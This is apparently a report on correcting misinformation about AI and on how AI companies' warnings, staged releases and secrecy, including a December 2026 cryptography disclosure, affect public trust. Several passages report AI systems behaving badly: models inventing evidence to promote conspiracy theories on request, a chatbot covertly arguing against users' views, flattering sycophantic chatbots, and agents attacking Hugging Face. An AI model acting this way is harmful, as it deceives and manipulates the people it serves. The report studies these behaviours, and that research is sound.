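Many corrections fail because few believers see them. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing for *Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2016 US Election* (2020) and found that fact-checks rarely reached the people who had read the false articles. If a correction lowers a reader's belief by 12 points on a 100-point scale, but only one believer in twenty sees it, average belief among all believers falls by 12/20, or 0.6 points.

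### Continued influence and backfire

People often go on using a claim after they have accepted that it is false. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that the fire was blamed on paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke and explosions. They did so less when the reports also gave another cause, such as arson. Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of this "continued influence" in 2020 and found that corrections reduce the effect of a false claim but on average don't remove it completely.

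Readers who are told only that Facebook's chatbots weren't plotting in 2017 will still wonder why the researchers intervened. A correction should also explain that the researchers did so because the bots' shorthand was useless for negotiating with people. Similarly, Harlan Stewart could say who was behind two of the viral Moltbook screenshots and what those people were selling.

Fact-checkers used to worry that corrections could strengthen a false belief. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and concluded that none reliably caused this "backfire effect". Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire is rare, and that false beliefs survive mainly because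 corrections wear off or never reach the people who need them.

Some research still holds the older view. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, call the potential for backfire "well established" but cite only the 2010 paper. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, some of those with more extreme views seemed to become more committed to them when a chatbot disagreed, but the researchers describe this finding as exploratory. Corrections may backfire with some people, but that is a poor reason to leave a false story uncorrected.

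Fear of repeating a false claim also led some journalists to adopt the "truth sandwich", which puts the claim between two true statements. FitzGerald and colleagues cite an experiment in which this format corrected beliefs less well than an ordinary fact-check but made readers less suspicious of the writer's motives.

### Talking people out of a theory

Ordinary corrections of conspiracy theories have small effects, perhaps because one fact-check can't address every believer's reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested individual replies from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against that evidence over three rounds,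 which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they had named fell by about 20 percent after a conversation with the model. It fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Belief had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation when participants in the first experiment were surveyed again ten days and two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The few participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, did not become reliably less confident in it.

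Most believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The Wall Street Journal therefore overstates the result when it writes that most participants changed their minds. But the researchers estimated that belief fell in every subgroup they examined, including people who called the theory extremely important to them. This is further evidence against a general backfire effect.

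### Why the conversations work

The model's facts and arguments seem to matter more than its manner. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,290 believers that removed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 points |
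| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Told not to use evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which did little. The other differences in the table could be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so some of those features may matter a little. The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument, so it is unclear which of them people need most.

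A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about something else. After subtracting that 1.4-point drop, the single message had about 79 percent of the full conversation's effect. A well-informed friend or official could write such a message without a chatbot, if they knew why the person believes the theory and had a specific answer.

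Politeness may matter more for making people willing to talk than for persuading them. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal about unpublished experiments in which condescension made an AI somewhat less effective. When people thought they were talking to a human expert, condescension didn't affect persuasion, but it made them less interested in talking to one.

### Whether the effect lasts outside the laboratory

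Other studies have found less lasting effects. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor at first corrected false beliefs better than a textbook did, but much of that advantage had disappeared two months later. Both groups still did better than a control group.

People also don't seem to learn how to spot the next false story. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people who judged news items with an AI's help for a month. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent while they had help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people may come to rely on the AI's judgement instead of their own.

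The bigger problem is getting believers to take part. Participants in these experiments were paid, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Rand's team has built bots for the social network Bluesky that check a post when somebody tags them, so both the post's author and onlookers can see the reply. Nobody has yet shown how much these replies change belief.

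AI persuasion can be much weaker in everyday use than in a dedicated conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people received a chatbot to use as they liked. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants after one openly persuasive conversation. Natural openings to raise a subject may be rare, so an AI company could not expect its chatbot to correct rumours about the company in passing.

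### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can also persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o raised belief almost as much.

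People also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it supported the theory. So a chatbot changing someone's mind is no evidence that it was right. This matters because some chatbots tell users that machines are becoming conscious.

The damage could be reversed, at least in the immediate term. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

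Instructing the standard model to use only accurate arguments reduced how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed how much it lowered belief. Sometimes the model began by gathering true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. At other times it misled people by selecting true facts and omitting their context, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

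When the researchers told newer models to promote a theory and let them invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since replaced these models, but the difference suggests that a model's training can determine whether it will spread a conspiracy theory on request.

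### People who distrust AI

Distrust of AI weakens the effect of the conversations but doesn't eliminate it. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people. Among those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, belief still fell 10.7 points more than in the control groups. Each extra point of trust on a 7-point scale added about 2 points to the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to hide that the debater is an AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that labeling the debater as an AI made no meaningful difference. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that belief in COVID-19 theories fell 7 points when participants knew they were debating an AI and about 13 when they thought it was a person. Participants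 saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed person. The comparison leaves out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and they may have been harder to persuade. The two studies may also differ because health is a more sensitive subject, or because people became warier of AI between them.

Accusations of bias reduce an AI's influence too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected common misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that the model was biased against their party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with an opposing politician. Their misconceptions weakened 28 percent less than those of participants who read no warning.

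All these experiments concern distrust of AI as a source of information. Someone who thinks that AI companies are plotting to seize control has a stronger reason to reject a chatbot's answer, because one of those companies made the chatbot. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI can talk people out of that kind of theory. Participants in the dialogue studies could choose any theory, so a few may have chosen one about AI, but the papers don't report separate results for them.

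The nearest evidence comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which had people discuss policy proposals with six AI models. About half of the proposals concerned chatbots themselves, such as how human-like they should be, and 44 percent of those who discussed these proposals said the conversation had changed their views. So people will accept arguments about AI from an AI. But the conversations were about policy, the models were not instructed to persuade, and nobody had accused them of anything. A direct test could give people who believe in an AI plot the same tailored message attributed to different sources, including the accused company's chatbot, a rival's chatbot and an independent human expert.

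### Warning people beforehand

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they see it. Warnings about techniques suit AI rumours because the details of the next rumour are hard to predict, but the methods tend to recur. For example, a short video could explain that a screenshot of an alarming post by an AI doesn't show what the AI's owner told it to write.

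*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known field trial, which used YouTube advertisements to show short videos explaining manipulation techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, about 22,600 people, made up of some of the viewers and a control group, answered one question asking them to identify a technique in a headline. The viewers did about 5 percent better. In a later trial on Instagram, which van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2025, young British adults who had seen a video about emotional manipulation did about 21 percentage points better than a control group on a similar question.

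These trials show that prebunking can cheaply teach large numbers of people to spot a technique in a single headline. But people who can do that may still not reject a rumour in a crisis, and neither trial concerned stories about AI.

Warnings that AI may try to persuade people have had larger effects, though only in online experiments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning roughly halved how much a chatbot changed their political views, without significantly reducing their trust in AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that an "AI-generated" label made no difference, but that showing people the chatbot's instructions cut its persuasive effect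 from about 13 points to 6.

These results are a problem for debunking with chatbots, because the same warnings might also make accurate corrections less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling believers that the AI would try to change their minds had no clear effect. One reason for the difference may be that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people instructions that included an order to hide the chatbot's purpose, which people could reasonably resent. People have less reason to resent a debunking chatbot that states its purpose openly, and conspiracy theorists have no hidden purpose to expose.

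### Better judgement or more doubt

Critics object that prebunking may make people doubt everything, including true reports. An experiment that shows people only false headlines can't tell the difference, because someone who rejects every headline gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore need to include true headlines and measure discernment, the ability to tell the two apart. A common measure comes from signal detection theory:

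d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The invented figures below show two ways acceptance of false headlines could fall from 40 to 26 percent.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
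| After it, if people become more doubtful | 55% | 26% | 0.77 |
| After it, if people become more discerning | 70% | 26% | 1.17 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used this kind of method to reanalyse studies of prebunking games and found that the games had mostly made players more inclined to call any headline false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) later combined 33 prebunking experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that prebunking improved discernment without making people more doubtful in general. The larger analysis deserves more weight, although its team included researchers who had developed some of the methods it assessed.

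*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) found that fact-checks and media-literacy tips lowered belief in true information as well as false. This matters for AI because some alarming reports about it are true. A campaign that taught people to laugh at every story about rogue agents would have made them less likely to believe that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

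### When nobody knows the cause

Stories are hardest to correct just after an incident, when people want an explanation at once but investigators don't yet know what happened. Speculation about Microsoft's outage in November 2026, for example, nearly tripled on its second day. An early explanation can meet this demand, but if it turns out to be wrong, believers can cite the change of story as evidence of a cover-up. The experiments on continued influence also suggest that some people will keep using the first explanation even after it is corrected.

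*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 after the first event and 1,042 after the second, already suspected a plot. Belief fell about 7 points more among those who discussed their suspicions with the AI than among those who discussed cats and dogs with it. The drop was also about 6 points larger than among those who read a list of 15 checked facts, so the list alone seems to have had very little effect.

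After the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motive, the model relied less on facts than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed that missing information isn't proof of a plot, and asked what evidence would count for or against one. Trust in the official explanation did not reliably rise, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet. It did rise after the Kirk shooting, when officials had more to report. The experiment didn't vary the model's strategy, so it can't show whether stressing the unknowns caused belief in the conspiracy theories to fall.

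The conversations had mixed effects on suspicions about later events. Two months after the first experiment, participants who had discussed the theory with the AI were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. The conversations in the Kirk experiment had no such effect on suspicions about a later shooting at a church.

Another problem is that the AI in these experiments argued against the idea of a plot before investigators had finished, and one day such a suspicion will be correct. The AI can also get the facts wrong. In 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death, it denied that anyone had murdered him, probably because its training data ended before the shooting. If an AI company released such a chatbot after an accident of its own, the chatbot's answers could become the best evidence for a conspiracy theory. It is safer for a chatbot to challenge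 unjustified certainty and leave open what the evidence hasn't settled.

### How to state uncertainty

Emergency planners, including those at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advise officials to say early what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out. After an AI incident, a company could say when the failure began, which systems it affected, which causes the logs have ruled out, and when the next update will come. If engineers are still checking whether an AI agent made the change, the company should say so rather than deny that AI was involved. Once engineers confirm a cause, the company should explain how it produced the failure, and leave earlier statements online with any corrections marked.

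Some of this advice has experimental support. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. A numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed, reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. Such numbers need a basis, however, and the homeland security secretary did not say how he had arrived at his "98 percent certainty" that no cyberattack had caused the November outages.

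*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes five survey experiments on forecasts about COVID-19. Playing down uncertainty could win support at first, but if experts later reversed their account, that could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science. This is the best available evidence against announcing a cause too soon.

The evidence for the advice as a whole is only moderate. The experiments on uncertainty used statistics and forecasts, not accidents with an unknown cause, and mostly measured trust only minutes later. Nobody has compared different company statements during a real AI incident. A company could prepare by testing draft statements about an invented outage, then telling some participants that the first explanation was wrong.

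## How developers' words and conduct affect public trust

An AI company can lose people's trust through how it describes its products and how it behaves, even if it corrects every false story about itself. It chooses how strongly to warn the public, when to release a model or a finding, and how to treat the people its business affects. Researchers have tested some kinds of warning in experiments, but evidence on the other choices comes mostly from single cases and from other industries.

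### What warnings do to people's worries

Critics often object that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival), immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing style.

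The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

The evidence on distraction is less clear. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the drop narrowly missed significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rise, calculated from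 the published p-value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a real drop of 0.42.

Warnings about extinction therefore probably don't distract readers from present harms, at least straight after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that such warnings could still influence which problems governments regulate and funders pay for. The experiments didn't measure trust in AI companies. They also used news headlines, so they can't show how people respond when the warning comes from the company selling the product.

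People may worry more about dangers close to their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than extinction did. Warnings may also change how people picture AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, people who read a text about AI's dangers then described AI in more human terms, which could make stories about machines with motives easier to believe.

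A company loses some trust when it puts warnings on its product. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that telling people about the risks of using chatbots for health information made them less willing to follow the advice, but no more confident about judging when to rely on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A label disclosing the flattery lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed how much its advice influenced them. A company should still print such a label, but fixing the flattery would help customers more.

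### Whether companies inform, advertise or frighten

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public soon. Such warnings can impress investors as well as alarm organisations such as hospitals.

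The best reason to treat such warnings as information is that developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else. They may also have a duty to mention unlikely dangers. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed extinction warnings as fearmongering, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This is a good argument for investigating the risk, but it doesn't show that a company's estimate of the risk is right.

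Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that developers' warnings about AI are advertising, because a machine that could end humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype" and complains that journalists repeat extinction odds of 10 or 20 percent without asking for evidence. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish article, argues that phrases like "rogue model" shift responsibility from the company to its product.

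The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a more careful version of the argument in the New York Times in December, which *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) summarises. Tufekci concedes that she can't prove the companies engineer panics, but argues that they profit from them, since panics lead to calls for rules that would hurt smaller rivals most. She adds that truly worried companies could slow down on their own. Anthropic did slow down for six weeks, while asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days.

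A company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, so its reluctance to pause is weak evidence that its warnings are insincere. A company can also believe a warning and profit from it. Statements against a company's own interest are more informative because they make poor advertising. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face.

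Some organisations do offer people money to spread fear or optimism about AI. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article, describes how a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client asked the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who makes popular science videos, to say that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had already chosen the papers she would cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. Build American AI, a group opposed to regulation, paid video creators $5,000 for each optimistic message. But these cases don't show that every warning is part of a scheme. *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) treats the September warnings as an orchestrated campaign. That is a hoax story unless someone can identify the organisers and what they are hiding.

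Others object to the tone. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but calls September's discussion absurd and irresponsible. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss economic and social upheaval. Hoes and Gilardi's results give little support to this concern.

A company might gain trust by admitting that it benefits from a warning. *Sustainability or Profitability?* (de Vries et al., 2015) found that people suspected an energy company of greenwashing more when it gave environmental reasons for a green investment than when it gave economic ones. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with an AI company. About half of Americans in Politico's September poll thought industry leaders believed their own warnings, so the companies still have some credibility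 to protect.

### Staged release since GPT-2

Staged release gives people access to a model, or to a finding, in steps. OpenAI made the practice well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the credibility of the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 and the second-largest's 6.72, so by that measure the final step added little to the danger.

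Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. The lack of misuse couldn't settle whether the model was dangerous, since either good precautions or a harmless model would explain it.

From 2020 OpenAI kept its best models on its own computers and let users send requests to them. It could then watch for abuse and cut people off, which is impossible once someone has downloaded a model. It could also charge for each request, so outsiders found it hard to tell whether safety or money mattered more to the company. In 2023 Meta let only approved researchers download its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked it within about a week.

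By 2026 companies were using staged release mainly to give defenders a head start. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave 12 organisations, including Apple, access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Huxiu objects that one web page both warned that there was no going back and listed a price of $125 per million output tokens (the fragments of words a model writes). Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which weakens the objection, although free credits can also help sell a product. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. No study has measured whether these measures make the public trust a company more.

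Discoveries are harder to release in stages than models. A company can lock up a model, but a mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone knows about it, and other researchers may find it. If the chance of that were 5 percent a month, a secret would have only about an even chance of lasting a year:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Some discoveries don't need to be kept secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

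### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect much of online banking and messaging. Engineers are gradually replacing them with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems that should also withstand future quantum computers.

The public heard about two separate discoveries within a week and easily confused them. On 30 November, Anthropic published the first, an attack on lattice cryptography, which is a post-quantum method. The attack would require a quantum computer far larger than anyone could build. The second discovery concerned encryption in use today, and the companies have kept the details secret. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) reports that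 a cryptic post by Anthropic researcher Steve Weis, shortly before the lattice work came out, fuelled rumours that the company had broken encryption.

The table combines accounts from *The world is not ending* (Parekh, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026), and *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

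| Date | What companies and officials did | What happened around them |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | An Anthropic engineer linked to a review group that promised a statement | Rumours that AI had broken RSA intensified |
| 30 November | Anthropic stayed silent until evening, then published the lattice research | People online advised one another to fill water jugs and print documents |
| 2 December | The NSA described a "significant threat"; a joint notice with two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" | Technology executives gave conflicting accounts of the danger |
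| 3 December | Neither company explained the secret findings | Bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent and cybersecurity shares rose |
| 5 December | The two companies issued a joint statement | Bitcoin rose about 3 percent, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon |

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

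The companies did not name the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that they also did not say whether the findings weaken the mathematics or break it completely. Hiding the methods makes sense because an attacker could copy them, but the companies gave no separate reason for hiding the dates. Dates might help a rival estimate how hard the work was, but they would also let the public judge whether the companies had reported the weaknesses as promptly as they said.

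People speculated about the missing details. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, called the findings a "big deal" after a briefing. In a post he later deleted, he suggested that they were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. The cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Worries about encryption can't explain all of Bitcoin's fall of more than 40 percent, which Sabin measures from early September, long before the warnings. But investors had a specific reason to worry, because Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove who authorised a payment, and the joint statement didn't reveal whether that was safe.

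Evidence about the wider public is mostly anecdotal. A columnist in The Straits Times had one friend who had bought a generator and another who kept water and tinned food in her shed (*Does the AI panic mean it’s time to stash cash*, 2026). YouGov asked Americans about their bank deposits on the day of the NSA's warning (*How safe or unsafe do you think the money*, 2026), but one day's answers aren't enough to tell whether fear rose or whether the joint statement later calmed it.

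Critics also disagreed about what the companies had done wrong. Lovelace blamed them for looking for weaknesses at all. Goldwasser (2026) answered that kind of objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, arguing that testing makes cryptography stronger. The joint statement cites her view that slowing honest research won't stop adversaries. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, worried more that the NSA would gain control over the research.

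### Why justified secrecy can look like concealment

A company protecting the public and a company protecting itself may publish the same vague statement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company is covering up misconduct. If 95 percent of guilty companies would withhold the details, and 90 percent of innocent ones would too, then withholding them should raise that estimate only slightly:

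(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of guilt in such a case. But it hides the facts that could have made guilt seem less likely, so anyone who began with a strong suspicion will keep it.

The true story also resembled a conspiracy theory. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies and the government had been discussing the progress privately since the summer, and that officials had asked the companies to pause this work. He compares the NSA's unpublicised checks on new models to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of them. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that two days later the NSA disputed reports that it had sought a pause. Several powerful groups had kept a matter of public interest secret and then given the public conflicting accounts. The story differed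 from a conspiracy theory only in lacking a harmful purpose, which is the hardest part for an outsider to check.

Denials can also reveal a secret. If a weakness could be in any of four algorithms, and a company truthfully says that three are safe, everyone knows it is in the fourth. A company with such a secret has to refuse to answer all questions of this kind, even when the answer would be reassuring. This may partly explain Anthropic's silence on 30 November. It could have said that the forthcoming research was about lattices and not RSA, but reporters might then have asked whether it had found anything else. Still, the research was hours from publication, so naming its subject would hardly have helped attackers.

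A company that withholds findings for honest reasons can make this easier to distinguish from a cover-up by accepting checks that a dishonest company would avoid. It could name independent experts who have seen the findings, and set a date for publishing them or explaining a further delay. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, a short code computed from the text. When the report came out, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that the company hadn't rewritten it. The joint statement includes none of these measures.

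Sabin warns of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the next warning because the last one sounded worse than it was. Weather research supports her concern. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with higher false alarm rates. People who heard in December that encryption had collapsed, and then saw their bank accounts unharmed, may remember the warnings as false alarms even if they weren't.

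### Advertising, concessions and a real say

Advertising is the easiest response to distrust, but probably one of the least effective. Monsanto's 1998 advertising campaign in Britain did not stop the decline in support for GM food. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on political advertising, with about 34,000 people, and found that one advertisement moved a candidate's rating by only about 0.05 points on a 5-point scale.

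Political spending buys access and votes in legislatures more directly than it buys public trust. Huxiu reports that Build American AI has more than $140 million in political money behind it, and that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, spent $8 million on advertisements supporting regulation. No published experiment shows how either campaign affected public trust. Large sums can also confirm people's suspicion that a company is powerful and self-serving, the two qualities that made people suspect the maker of DiCa, a fictional car device.

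Developers can address a complaint directly by making concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills, and to stop seeking local tax breaks. The promise addressed the most common objection to data centres, which is higher bills. Yet opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer. It might have risen further without the promise, and many people may not have heard of the promise or believed it.

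Payments can also backfire when they look like bribes. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site in their community. About 51 percent said yes, but only about 25 percent did when the offer included a yearly payment to each resident. A company that pays for its own data centre's electricity is preventing a harm, which should look less like a bribe than paying the neighbours would, but nobody has tested the difference for data centres.

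A fair process may matter as much as money. In a national survey of 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine, Hoen and colleagues (2019) found that people who thought the planning process had been fair also viewed the turbines more favourably. People who like turbines may judge the process more kindly, so the correlation doesn't prove that fairness wins support. Residents also need the power to change the outcome. Thousands of people were invited to speak in Britain's GM Nation debate, but the government then approved a GM crop that most of them had opposed. To give residents a real say, a data centre developer would have to disclose the customer's name before the hearing and accept that the town may refuse.

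Outside evaluators could challenge an AI model before its release, much as people can challenge a proposed building at a public hearing. Tufekci recommends audits, liability and access for independent researchers, and most Americans favour independent safety standards. An evaluator has real influence only if it can choose its own tests, publish without the company's permission and delay a release. No study has measured whether this kind of evaluation raises public trust. Zhao and colleagues linked suspicion to whether an app served its users, but not to how transparent people thought AI was. Audits may therefore reassure people more by changing what companies do than by only producing more documents.

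### When managing opinion becomes manipulation

A company could use this research to escape scrutiny. The experiments on the fictional shopping app show that people suspect a plot less when they read that an app needs instructions from its users. A company could reduce suspicion by making its software ask permission, or by changing only the description. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Changing only the description fits that definition, and so does a paid script that a video creator presents as a personal opinion, whichever side pays for it. One useful test is whether the message would still persuade people who knew who paid for it and why.

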